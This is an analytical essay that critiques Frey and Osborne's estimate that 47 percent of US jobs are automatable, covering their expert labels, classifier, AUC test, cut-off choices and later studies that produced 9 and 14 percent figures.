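Frey and Osborne had no data from which to estimate such an error rate, so they assumed that the two probabilities were equal.

A prediction can differ from an occupation's label when similar occupations are labeled differently. The classifier put six of the 70 occupations on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels.

| Occupation | Hand label | Predicted probability |
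|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 |
| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 0.59 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |

*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, points to the same six and notes that they are among the occupations the experts were most confident about. Either the experts were wrong about some of their surest cases, or the nine ratings omit something the experts noticed. The classifier's results don't show which explanation is right. The classifier was also trained on these labels, so the disagreements would probably have been larger if it had been trained without them.

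The classifier gave law clerks a probability of 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 it gave judges, whom the experts labeled 0. Paralegals, whom the experts labeled 1, scored 0.94. Law clerks research cases, as paralegals do, and help judges with their decisions, so either comparison is reasonable. Because 0.41 is so close to 0.5, it suggests that the label for law clerks is uncertain more than that it is wrong.

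The classifier may have been right about surveyors by accident. The experts labelled them automatable, which is doubtful because they assumed that the data would be available, and surveyors' work is to collect it. The classifier gave surveyors a probability of 0.38, but it could not have taken data collection into account because none of the nine ratings measures it. It gave surveying and mapping technicians, who also collect measurements, a probability of 0.96.

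### Waiters and the end of Eatsa

The classifier's output differs most from the labels for waiters. Osborne and Frey cited the restaurant chain Eatsa as proof that the classifier was right. They also wrote that the classifier had examined similarities between waiters' tasks and those of other occupations, but it used only the nine ratings, not the task lists.

When they wrote this in April 2018, most of Eatsa's restaurants had already closed. *High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units*, an October 2017 article in the trade magazine Restaurant Business, reported that the chain had shut five of its seven sites, in New York, Washington and Berkeley. Customers had ordered quinoa bowls on a tablet or phone and collected them from numbered cubbies, with a "concierge" nearby to answer questions. A spokeswoman said the main difficulty was getting the food right. According to *Eatsa partners with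 Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* (Axios, 2019), the company had closed its last restaurant by July 2019 and was selling ordering technology to other restaurants.

The closures do not show that the experts' label was right, since a restaurant can fail because of its menu, and other restaurants were interested in the technology. But Eatsa was weak evidence against the label even while it was open. Restaurant Business describes it as a quick-service chain, and customers of such chains usually order at a counter, so the workers Eatsa did without were mostly counter attendants, whom Frey and Osborne list as a separate occupation with a probability of 0.96. A restaurant with table service would have been a better test.

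Other experts were also skeptical about automating waiters' work. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) surveyed 35 Austrian specialists in machine learning and industry in December 2017 and January 2018. They asked whether technology would take over a significant part of each occupation's characteristic tasks within ten years, a much weaker condition than full automation. Only 18 percent of those who answered for waiters said yes.

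### How well the classifier fits the 70 labels

Walsh gives three measures of the classifier's performance on the 70 occupations, of which the experts had labeled 37 as 1 and 33 as 0. Its precision was 94 percent, the share of the occupations it classed as automatable that the experts had labeled 1. Its sensitivity was 81 percent, the share of the experts' ones that it classed as automatable. Its specificity was 94 percent, the share of the experts' zeros that it classed as not automatable. Only one set of counts fits these percentages: the classifier agreed with the experts on 30 of the ones and 31 of the zeros.

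| | Classed as automatable | Classed as not automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled 1 | 30 | 7 |
| Labeled 0 | 2 | 31 |

Walsh does not state the cut-off, but applying one of 0.7 to the probabilities in Frey and Osborne's appendix gives exactly these numbers. At 0.5, the classifier would have matched 35 of the occupations labelled 1 and 29 of those labelled 0.

The classifier thus agreed with 61 of the 70 labels, or 87 percent. This figure measures its fit to its training data, because it was trained on all 70 labels. The half-split test is better evidence of how well it predicts labels outside its training data.

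The seven missed occupations are surveyors, law clerks, cost estimators, market research analysts, motorboat operators, city bus drivers and delivery drivers. Bus drivers scored 0.67 and delivery drivers 0.69. Both scores are closer to the experts' label than to the opposite one, and the two occupations count as misses only because the cut-off is 0.7.

### From probabilities to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7, low risk if it was below 0.3 and medium risk if it was in between. They then added up 2010 employment in each group. The high-risk group had 47 percent of employment, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs, and this share became the paper's most famous number. The medium-risk group had 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent.

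This sum includes every job in an occupation with a probability of 0.71 and none in an occupation with 0.69, instead of weighting jobs by their probabilities. Frey and Osborne gave no reason for choosing 0.7, and Coelli and Borland say any such cut-off is necessarily arbitrary. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share for other cut-offs, and for two models they trained on the same labels and ratings. One was a plain logistic regression, and the other added squared ratings and interactions between the bottlenecks.

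| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's classifier | Logistic regression | Regression with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Their figure at a cut-off of 0.7 is 48.2 percent instead of 47, probably because their employment data differ slightly. With the original classifier, the share of jobs at high risk falls from almost two-thirds at a cut-off of 0.5 to under a third at 0.9. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.65 adds almost five percentage points, because several large occupations, including janitors, maids and delivery drivers, have probabilities just under 0.7.

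The regression with added terms is much less sensitive to the cut-off because it gives most occupations probabilities close to 0 or 1, so few are near any cut-off. This doesn't make it more reliable, since a model with so many terms can easily produce probabilities that are too extreme when it is trained on only 70 labels.

### Why the probabilities form two peaks

The original classifier also produced many probabilities near 0 and 1 and fewer in the middle. Only 19 percent of the jobs have a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that covers 40 percent of the scale.

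Frey and Osborne interpreted the two peaks as two waves of automation. In the first, computers would replace most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production. Progress would then slow on a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on perception and manipulation. The second wave would come only after computers had overcome the bottlenecks of creative and social intelligence. As evidence, they noted that medium-risk occupations have high ratings for dexterity and cramped work spaces, and include most installation, maintenance and repair work.

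This interpretation treats the probability as an estimate of when machines will be able to do a job. But the experts judged whether existing equipment could do it, so a probability of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell yes from no. The results for repair jobs also have a simpler explanation. None of the 70 labeled occupations belongs to the installation, maintenance and repair group, and the nearest labeled examples are probably plumbers, labeled 0, and sheet metal workers, labeled 1. With few labels nearby, and those in conflict, the classifier would give repair jobs middling probabilities however robotics develops.

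In 2018 Osborne and Frey instead interpreted the two peaks as showing the model's confidence, and argued that its success in predicting held-out labels supports this confidence. But they measured this success by the AUC, which depends only on the order of the occupations. Halving every occupation's score *f* would leave the order and the AUC unchanged but move every probability toward 0.5. Waiters would go from 0.94 to 0.80, and only occupations previously above about 0.84 would remain above 0.7. By Coelli and Borland's figures, the high-risk share would fall from 48 to about 39 percent. The AUC therefore cannot show that the peaks should be as far apart as they are.

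Coelli and Borland think the peaks are probably an artifact of using a logistic model and of dividing the labels almost evenly into ones and zeros. Stephany and Lorenz tested a similar idea with their Austrian survey, which covered 100 common occupations. They first fitted a model to yes-or-no labels, keeping only the 45 occupations on which at least 75 percent of the experts agreed. They fitted a second model to the average answer for each occupation, including those on which the experts were divided. The first model produced two peaks and the second produced a single hump in the middle, but the ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

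Both of their models use the logistic curve, so the curve alone cannot cause the peaks. The models differ in their labels. The yes-or-no model learned only from occupations on which most experts agreed, and it treated 80 percent agreement as certainty. The Oxford group had similarly labeled only the occupations it felt sure about and recorded no degrees of doubt. American Action Forum had suggested including the disputed occupations and calculating probabilities from the disagreement, which is close to what the model of averages does.

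The single hump may also be misleading. If half the experts say yes, the average is 0.5, but the occupation may be entirely automatable or not automatable at all. The Austrian comparison shows that the same experts can produce either shape, depending on how researchers record their answers. The gap in the middle of the Oxford probabilities is therefore poor evidence for a pause between two waves of automation.

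## What refitting the 70 labels reveals

Frey and Osborne's main evidence for their method was its AUC of 0.894 in the held-out test. Other researchers have since fitted new models to the same 70 labels, using different variables and fitting methods. Their results help separate what is in the labels from what the original classifier added.

### What the held-out test verified

Frey and Osborne introduced the test to examine the accuracy of their subjective assessments. They reported that the algorithm had "verified" that their judgments were systematically related to the O*NET ratings, and began the next paragraph with "Having validated our approach". But showing that the labels are related to the ratings is a much weaker result than showing that the approach is valid.

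The AUC shows that the labels follow a pattern. If the group had labeled occupations carelessly or at random, no model could have predicted the held-out labels, and the AUC would have been close to 0.5. With 37 ones and 33 zeros, chance would rarely move it more than about 0.14 from 0.5.

But the pattern the classifier learned need not be true. If the group had got every label backwards, with a 1 for surgeons and a 0 for data entry keyers, the classifier would have learned the reversed pattern just as easily. Every probability *p* would have become 1 − *p*, and the AUC would still have been 0.894.

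Nobody thinks the labels are backwards, but the AUC wouldn't reveal a less extreme shared mistake either. If the group overrated what computers could do in offices, correcting a few of the office labels might lower the AUC, because the corrected labels would fit the pattern less well.

Coelli and Borland suggest that machine-learning specialists might share such a mistake because experts tend to overrate the impact of their own field. They cite research on surgeons' judgments of their own treatments, which is only an analogy. Nobody has measured the Oxford group's bias, but the held-out test could not have detected any such bias.

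Walsh had already warned in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the accuracy of all 702 scores depends on the accuracy of the 70 labels. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that verifying the classifications would take more detailed expert input. Asking more experts could show whether the labels were peculiar to the Oxford group, but it would still only compare opinions with other opinions.

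In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey defended the test as a way to choose between their model and a rival one from the OECD. They argued that performance on the 70 labels was "the only reasonable way" to compare the models, since both relied on those labels. That is right if the aim is to find the model that best reproduces the labels, but that model isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

In the same article, Osborne and Frey praise the classifier for contradicting the experts about waiters. But when waiters are among the held-out occupations, a high probability for them lowers the AUC, because the test treats the experts' label of 0 as correct. To count both agreement with the labels and this disagreement as accuracy, Osborne and Frey need other evidence about which labels are wrong.

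### How precise the AUC is

Each test half contained 35 occupations. If 18 were labeled 1 and 17 were labeled 0, for example, the classifier had 306 pairs to rank, but each occupation appeared in many of them. Moving a single occupation labeled 1 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/18, or about 0.056. The usual formula for the standard error of an AUC also gives about 0.056 for a test of this size and an AUC near 0.9, so a single split could easily have given 0.84 or 0.95.

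Frey and Osborne averaged results over 100 splits, which removes most of the luck in how the labels were divided but not the luck in which occupations were labelled, because every split uses the same 70. Applying the formula to all 70 gives a standard error of about 0.04 and a rough 95 percent range of 0.82 to 0.97 for the published AUC. This range assumes that the 70 are a fair sample of occupations, but the group chose them because it felt sure about them.

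Frey and Osborne published no standard errors. Their preferred model scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. Both models used the same splits, so some of the error cancels out. The gap may well be real, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little.

### One variable does as well as nine

In *The Future of Work* (2015), an Oxford student project that Osborne supervised, Perkio tested which O*NET variables best predict the 70 labels. She took 67 variables with data for all or nearly all of the occupations and trained a Gaussian process classifier on each one, then on various combinations.

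She used the same preferred covariance function as Frey and Osborne but the simpler Laplace approximation, which fits one bell curve around the most probable scores. With the original nine variables, her classifier had an average AUC of 0.871 over 100 half-splits, compared with Frey and Osborne's 0.894. She attributes the difference to the approximation.

Originality alone reached 0.880.

| O*NET variable | Among the original nine? | AUC on its own |
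|---|---|---|
| Originality | Yes | 0.88 |
| Service orientation | No | 0.85 |
| Social perceptiveness | Yes | 0.85 |
| Inductive reasoning | No | 0.84 |
| Learning strategies | No | 0.84 |
| Fine arts | Yes | 0.71 |
| Negotiation | Yes | 0.71 |
| Persuasion | Yes | 0.71 |
| Assisting and caring for others | Yes | 0.66 |
| Manual dexterity | Yes | 0.55 |
| Finger dexterity | Yes | 0.42 |
| Cramped work space | Yes | 0.42 |

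The gap between 0.880 and 0.871 is far too small to show that one variable is better than nine, but the other eight added nothing that this classifier could use to rank held-out occupations. The three perception and manipulation variables were close to useless on their own. Two of them scored below 0.5, which can happen when a variable has no real relation to the labels, because if one half of the data shows a slight pattern by chance, the other half tends to show the opposite.

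Perkio concluded that computers are most limited in originality. That reads too much into the labels, because the group that assigned them had already named creativity as a bottleneck to automation.

Originality may also be a proxy for something broader. Inductive reasoning and learning strategies predicted the labels nearly as well, and neither is especially creative. Most of the occupations labeled 0 involve non-routine mental work, so any rating that is high for professionals and low for clerks and drivers should predict the labels fairly well.

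### Why different measures choose different variables

Perkio preferred the marginal likelihood to the AUC as her main measure. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the whole set of labels under the model, averaged over the functions the model allows. She could calculate it once on all 70 labels, without splitting them. A higher (less negative) log marginal likelihood is better.

Perkio tried every pair of the 67 variables, and the best by this measure was originality and service orientation, which O*NET defines as actively looking for ways to help people. The pair scored −1,721.90, barely better than originality alone at −1,723.87. Adding a third variable lowered the score to −1,875.75, and with twenty variables it was −5,058.24. She attributed the decline to overlap between the variables and the difficulty of learning so many relationships from 70 examples.

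Another explanation is that the search missed the best settings, which is probable if adding the third variable lowered the score. Her classifier had a separate length scale for each variable, and a very long length scale makes a variable irrelevant. The best three-variable model should therefore score at least as well as the best two-variable model, because giving the third variable a very long length scale has the same effect as leaving it out.

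Her scores, like Frey and Osborne's log-likelihoods, are also puzzlingly low, because giving all 70 occupations a probability of 0.5 would score about −48.5. Her finding that two variables are best is therefore weak, and her AUC results are easier to trust.

The best variables depended on the measure. Social perceptiveness ranked first by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a variable reduces uncertainty about the label. Gross body coordination alone had an AUC of only 0.555, but adding it to originality raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.942, well above that of the original nine variables. By marginal likelihood, the same pair was worse than either variable alone.

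Perkio took this as a reason to choose the measure carefully. It is also a reason for caution about the sample, because anyone who compares many combinations on the same 70 labels will find some that do well by luck. The score of 0.942 is less than two standard errors above 0.871.

She also tried to blend ten ratings into three, which meant estimating 31 numbers from 70 labels. The search found more than 150 local optima, settings that no small change would improve. The best blend scored −4,112, hardly better than the −4,116 average for randomly generated blends.

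### Similar AUCs, different probabilities

Perkio published the probabilities from her model with originality and service orientation for a selection of occupations. Many differ widely from Frey and Osborne's.

| Occupation | Hand label | Frey and Osborne | Perkio, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Paralegals | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
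| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 0 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

Telemarketers came first in the original ranking, but they would not count as high risk in Perkio's model at a cut-off of 0.7. Her highest listed probability is 0.86, for file clerks, and her lowest is about 0.13.

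Her choice of variables cannot explain all of this, because her own classifier gave probabilities even closer to 0.5 when she ran it on the original nine variables than when she used two. So two Gaussian process classifiers with the same labels and the same nine ratings had similar AUCs but gave quite different probabilities. The approximation and the fitted settings evidently have a large effect on how many occupations score above 0.7, and the two classifiers' AUCs are too similar to be a basis for choosing between them.

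Frey and Osborne claim that their classifier corrects mistaken labels, but which labels look mistaken can depend on the variables and the fitting method. Both models classify waiters, hunters and maids differently from the experts. These jobs have modest ratings for originality, and the experts probably had other reasons for labeling them 0, such as the physical work. But only the original classifier differs from the experts on surveyors and law clerks. There is no independent answer to show whether the experts or the classifier is right.

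Adding one variable can substantially change an occupation's estimated probability of automation. For mathematicians, who have no hand label, Perkio's classifier gave 0.84 using only service orientation, because they rate low on helping people, and 0.33 using only originality. With both variables, it gave 0.49. Few labeled occupations combine such high originality with such low service orientation, so the estimate stayed close to the classifier's starting value of 0.5.

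### Do the labels treat dexterity as a bottleneck?

Frey and Osborne's paper sketches how they expected the probability of automation to fall as a job demands more perception and manipulation. Telemarketers are at the low end of those demands, boilermakers in the middle and surgeons at the high end. Coelli and Borland's regressions show how far the labels and the predicted probabilities depart from this pattern.

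They made three comparisons, shown in the columns below. The first column is the average rating of the occupations labeled 1 minus the average for those labeled 0. The second is the slope of the rating against Frey and Osborne's predicted probability, for 698 occupations. The third comes from a logistic regression of the 70 labels on all nine variables together, and gives the change in the log-odds of a 1 for each extra point on a rating when the other eight stay the same. For a bottleneck, all three figures should be negative. Standard errors are in parentheses.

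| O*NET variable | Difference between hand labels | Slope with predicted probability | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | −0.07 (0.16) | 0.27 (0.07) | 2.36 (1.18) |
| Manual dexterity | 0.26 (0.30) | 1.07 (0.12) | −1.78 (0.59) |
| Cramped work space | −0.02 (0.16) | 0.42 (0.07) | −2.18 (0.82) |
| Originality | −1.00 (0.16) | −1.60 (0.05) | −2.05 (1.35) |
| Fine arts | −0.49 (0.16) | −0.83 (0.11) | −0.99 (1.75) |
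| Social perceptiveness | −0.91 (0.15) | −1.24 (0.05) | −7.92 (2.74) |
| Negotiation | −0.68 (0.16) | −1.08 (0.06) | 4.64 (2.15) |
| Persuasion | −0.82 (0.16) | −1.21 (0.05) | −2.49 (1.89) |
| Assisting and caring for others | −1.10 (0.30) | −1.33 (0.12) | −0.14 (0.41) |

In the first two comparisons, the creative and social variables behave as expected and the perception and manipulation variables do not.

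The regression with all nine variables supports Frey and Osborne more than Coelli and Borland's discussion suggests. Coelli and Borland emphasize the positive coefficients on finger dexterity and negotiation, but the coefficients on manual dexterity and cramped work space are negative, each more than two standard errors from zero. Among jobs with similar creative and social demands, the experts seem to have been less willing to give a 1 to those with more handwork or tighter spaces. The simple comparison does not show this pattern because it does not control for creative and social demands.

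As Coelli and Borland say, these coefficients should be interpreted cautiously because the variables within each bottleneck are correlated. For example, occupations labeled 1 have lower negotiation scores, yet in the joint regression an extra point of negotiation raises the probability of a 1 by 37 percentage points on average, while an extra point of social perceptiveness lowers it by 63. Negotiating is unlikely to make a job easier to automate. Jobs that need one of these skills usually need the other, and 70 labels are too few to separate their effects. The same doubt applies, perhaps less strongly, to the encouraging results for manual dexterity and cramped spaces.

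In Perkio's plot, the occupations labeled 1 cluster where originality and gross body coordination are both low. This is some evidence that the experts did consider physical work, though they may have thought of it as moving the whole body, which none of the nine variables measures directly.

Coelli and Borland mainly blame the hand labels for the odd results on dexterity, but judging by their own figures, the classifier also seems to have contributed. The slope for manual dexterity was 1.07 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, but 0.41 with those from the plain logistic regression and 0.36 with those from the regression with added terms. For cramped work space, the slope fell from 0.42 to −0.10 and 0.02, neither clearly different from zero. They note that the relations are weaker in their models, but say they cannot explain the difference without knowing more about how Frey and Osborne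 constructed their predictions.

So the labels explain why dexterity does not clearly protect a job, while much of the positive relation between dexterity and the predicted probabilities comes from the original classifier. The 70 labels are too few for a much more detailed diagnosis. Coelli and Borland tried to add further interactions between the variables to their larger regression, but could not estimate the model.

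### A student study that took the labels as true

In the University of Minnesota study *A Statistical Investigation on Workforce Automation*, Jacobson used the same 70 labels to train a model with different variables. Jacobson acknowledges that the labels are subjective but writes "we will consider them true" when fitting the model.

Jacobson found Frey and Osborne's variables vague and wanted ones lawmakers would understand. His logistic regression used wages, the education required for entry, on-the-job training, programming skill and O*NET's measure of how automated a job already is, along with a few controls. He trained it on 40 of the labeled occupations, tested it on the other 30, and then applied it to 608 occupations.

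For comparison, Jacobson trained a logistic regression with the original nine variables on the same 40 occupations. The fitting procedure failed to converge and produced probabilities very close to 0 or 1. This typically happens when some combination of the variables separates the ones from the zeros perfectly, so larger coefficients always fit better and there is no best fit to reach. The nine variables still had a higher AUC on the 30 test occupations than his own variables did, but the comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one split and the standard error is roughly 0.06. He proposed asking computer scientists at Minnesota to label more occupations, which might solve the convergence problem.

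His most surprising result was that jobs requiring more education were more automatable once the model allowed for wages, training and the other variables. He suggested that the training and pay that accompany education may protect workers, rather than education itself. The evidence is weak. The education coefficient had a *p*-value of 0.14, so a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur about one time in seven if education had no effect. The model also had to estimate about 14 coefficients from 40 labels. One category of on-the-job training had a coefficient of 11.6, which multiplies the odds of automation by about 100,000. Training is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the estimates are probably unstable.

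Pay is also a problematic predictor. The Oxford group asked what machines could do, and higher pay does not make a task harder to automate. Osborne and Frey made a similar objection to another study that used workers' income and education, arguing that it had treated outcomes as inputs. Average pay may still help to predict the labels, since well-paid jobs often need skills that the experts thought computers lacked, but it does not identify those skills.

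Jacobson acknowledged a related difficulty, that the measure of current automation is very close to what the model is supposed to predict. He then used the model's probabilities to study wages and found that occupations with a higher risk of automation tend to pay less. But he had included hourly wages in the model, with a negative coefficient, so some of that relation was built into the probabilities.

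## How other studies built on the labels and the predicted probabilities

Perkio and Jacobson fitted new models to the 70 hand labels but covered only US occupations. Other researchers wanted estimates for individual workers, for other countries, or for jobs as described in advertisements. Frey and Osborne had published both the 70 labels and the 702 predicted probabilities, so these researchers could train new models to predict either.

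### Labels and probabilities as targets

A hand label is a person's opinion about an occupation, while a predicted probability is the output of a model. For example, the model calculated the 0.99 for telemarketers, and no person chose that number after reading their task list.

Researchers who train a model on the hand labels pass on the experts' mistakes. If they train it on the probabilities, they pass on the classifier's mistakes as well. Suppose a new model describes jobs by some set of characteristics, such as workers' answers to a survey. For jobs with the same characteristics, the model learns the average of the published probabilities, *p*. With *z* again standing for the true label, that average has two parts:

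average of *p* = average of *z* + average of (*p* − *z*)

The last term is the classifier's average error for jobs of that kind. Surveying more workers makes the estimate of *p* more precise but does not reduce this error. The error would cancel out only if it were unrelated to the new characteristics. That is unlikely, because the classifier's errors depend on the O*NET ratings and most surveys of work measure similar things. For example, the published probabilities rise with manual dexterity much more steeply than the hand labels justify. A new model trained on these probabilities would tend to learn that working with one's hands makes a job easier to automate.

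Frey and Osborne calculated all 702 probabilities from the same 70 labels. A researcher who treats the probabilities as independent observations will therefore be too confident in the results.

Some researchers convert the probabilities back into binary labels by counting every occupation above 0.7 as automatable. This reverses nine of the 70 labels assigned by hand, including those for waiters and city bus drivers.

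Researchers might still use the probabilities when a dataset contains too few of the 70 labeled occupations to train on. Also, if Frey and Osborne are right that their classifier corrects isolated mistakes, some of the nine reversals are improvements, though there is no independent evidence of which ones.

### Applying US scores to other countries

The simplest way to reuse the probabilities is to apply them to another country's employment figures, which requires no new model. A researcher matches each occupation to its US counterpart and calculates the share of workers in occupations whose US probability is above the cut-off.

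*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) lists several studies that used the US scores. Pajarinen and Rouvinen estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland were at risk, and Brzeski and Burk estimated 59 percent in Germany. Bowles's estimates for European countries ranged from 45 to more than 60 percent, with the highest in the south. Coelli and Borland also list studies of Australia, Norway, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Africa, and a World Bank report on 40 developing countries.

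As Arntz and colleagues point out, this method assumes that an occupation carries the same risk everywhere, so countries can differ only in how many people work in each occupation. But O*NET describes how Americans do the job. If people elsewhere use other equipment or divide the tasks differently, the US score is for a different job from theirs. The assumption is therefore easier to accept for Finland than for a country where farm workers have no tractors.

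Matching the occupations is also difficult. Most countries outside the United States use the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) or something close to it, and its categories do not always correspond to the American ones. For example, the US system puts compliance officers among business and financial occupations, but the closest ISCO match Pouliakas (2018) found in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* was a category of process control technicians.

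### Nine percent: a survey of workers

Arntz and colleagues objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same risk. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks people in many countries what they do at work. In their estimates, two bookkeepers who report different tasks can have different probabilities of automation.

They used Frey and Osborne's predicted probabilities as their target. According to Coelli and Borland, they estimated how these probabilities were related to the tasks that US workers reported, and used this relation to calculate a probability for each worker. The US data identified occupations only by broad two-digit groups, so the researchers could not tell which of the 702 probabilities applied to each worker. Pouliakas reports that they handled this by multiple imputation, which fills in missing data with several plausible values instead of a single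 guess.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) concluded that 9 percent of US jobs were automatable, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

Arntz and colleagues say the figure is lower because people in the same occupation do different tasks, and because even occupations with high scores include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. But the Oxford group was supposed to give a 0 to any occupation with even one such task. If many high-scoring occupations include them, some of the labels or scores are wrong, and a model that uses the scores as correct answers is poorly suited to finding those errors.

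### Fourteen percent: finer occupation codes

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, returned to the hand labels. They also used PIAAC, but trained their model only on the Canadian sample, because it was much larger than any other country's and its four-digit occupation codes let them identify workers in the labeled occupations. They aimed to capture the same bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne had taken from the experts' discussion.

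They then applied the model to workers in 32 countries. About 14 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7, and another 32 percent were between 0.5 and 0.7. The share above 0.7 ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia.

Temizel (2020), in *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeated Nedelkoska and Quintini's analysis for 33 countries. Temizel was concerned that they had chosen Canada for its sample size without showing that its data gave the best model, and so compared models trained on different countries. The overall result was again about 14 percent, with 10 percent for the United States, so the choice of Canada probably doesn't explain the low figure. The thesis doesn't test the labels, because Temizel's model also relied on them.

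### Matching the labels to European job titles

Pouliakas trained his 2018 model on the hand labels too, using a survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. In 2014 the survey asked about 49,000 employees in the 28 EU countries how important various skills were in their jobs and how often they did routine tasks. About 14,000 also described their jobs in their own words. Pouliakas searched these descriptions for keywords, such as "checkout assistant" for cashiers, and matched 3,471 people to 68 of the 70 labeled occupations.

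He gave each person the label of their occupation, fitted a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each country, and used it to estimate the risk of automation for everyone else in the survey. The median employee had an estimated 51 percent probability of being in an automatable job.

| Probability of automation | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40% |
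| 0.3 to 0.5 | 34% |
| Below 0.3 | 12% |

The sample of 3,471 is less informative than its size suggests, because it contains only 68 judgments about automation. All the accountants, for example, share one label. Most of the matches were in a few common occupations, including accountants, maids, cashiers, cooks, waiters and nurses. These occupations count many times here, whereas each occupation counted once in Frey and Osborne's training set. This gives more weight to the accountants' label of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the all-tasks rule, and to the labels for waiters and maids, which the original classifier contradicted.

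The survey was also a rough substitute for O*NET. It had no question about cramped work spaces or fine arts. Pouliakas measured finger and manual dexterity with a question about technical skills, which included specialist knowledge and knowledge of a company's products. His measures of social intelligence included foreign languages.

Most results were what economists would expect, with routine work raising the probability of automation and autonomy lowering it. But jobs in which learning was important also had a higher probability. Pouliakas suggests this is because workers whose jobs are changing have more to learn. The large number of accountants may also have contributed, since they have a label of 1 and must keep up with new rules.

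Pouliakas's results for individual countries are hard to reconcile with the transferred US scores. The estimated risk for German employees was 36 percent, among the lowest in the EU. If 59 percent of German workers had probabilities above 0.7, both the average and the median would be above 36 percent. Pouliakas gives little weight to the country figures because the national samples were small and not randomly drawn.

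### Predicting the predictions from job advertisements

In a later study, *Artificial intelligence and job automation*, Pouliakas (2021) used the probabilities instead. He took data from millions of online job advertisements that Cedefop had collected across Europe between July 2018 and July 2020. For each of 379 occupations, he recorded which of 39 work activities the advertisements mentioned, such as operating vehicles or thinking creatively.

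He considered training on the hand labels but could not match 18 of the 70 occupations to the advertisements. He also argued that other researchers had widely used and corroborated Frey and Osborne's estimates. But wide use doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and studies that train on the same labels or scores cannot independently corroborate them.

Pouliakas first used lasso regression, which drops variables that add little to the prediction, to find the activities most closely related to the probabilities. Inspecting equipment and operating vehicles were associated with higher probabilities, and coaching people and thinking creatively with lower ones. "Assisting and caring for others" was also associated with higher probabilities, although occupations with high O*NET ratings for this item tend to have lower ones. Pouliakas explains that the advertisements mostly used such terms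 to describe helping customers, and that employers seldom recruit nurses through online advertisements. This association disappeared when he ignored activities that appeared in under 1 percent of an occupation's advertisements.

He then counted occupations with probabilities of at least 0.7 as automatable and trained eight kinds of model to predict which occupations met that threshold. He set aside a fifth of the occupations for testing. The best models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, classified about 70 percent of occupations correctly. When he replaced the advertisements with O*NET's ratings of work activities, the best result rose to 77 or 78 percent.

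Pouliakas found that the new model agreed with Frey and Osborne's classifier about seven times out of ten. He describes this as correctly predicting whether an occupation is automatable, but if the classifier was wrong about an occupation, a correct prediction by the new model counted as an error.

The better result with O*NET has a similar problem. Frey and Osborne had calculated the target from O*NET ratings, which gave other O*NET ratings an advantage. Pouliakas takes the result as a sign that assessments by experts and workers describe jobs better than advertisements do, which may still be true. The test scores are probably also somewhat too high, because he used all 379 occupations to choose the activities before setting any aside for testing.

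### Why the estimates are 47, 14 and 9 percent

All three estimates derive from the same 70 labels, so the experts' opinions alone cannot explain why the estimates differ. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each of which can be tested.

Arntz and colleagues, and later Nedelkoska and Quintini, attribute their lower estimates to variation among workers in the same occupation. If that is the main reason, risk should vary widely among workers in a high-scoring occupation, and many should fall below 0.7. Osborne and Frey doubt that jobs such as taxi driver or cashier vary so much, and they asked the OECD to publish the distribution of risk within each occupation. They also argue that employers would make tasks more uniform to take advantage of new technology. For example, farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but in developed countries nearly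 all of them eventually adopted the tractor.

Simple arithmetic also limits how much this variation can explain. Suppose an occupation has a score of 0.9, and the probabilities of its individual workers average 0.9. At most a third of them can be at or below 0.7, since even if everyone else had a probability of 1,

1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.9

By Coelli and Borland's figures, 31 percent of US workers are in occupations with scores above 0.9. Even if individual workers' risks varied around those scores, at least two-thirds of these workers, or about 21 percent of the workforce, would still be at high risk. The high-risk share can fall to 9 or 10 percent only if the average risk in those occupations is also lower.

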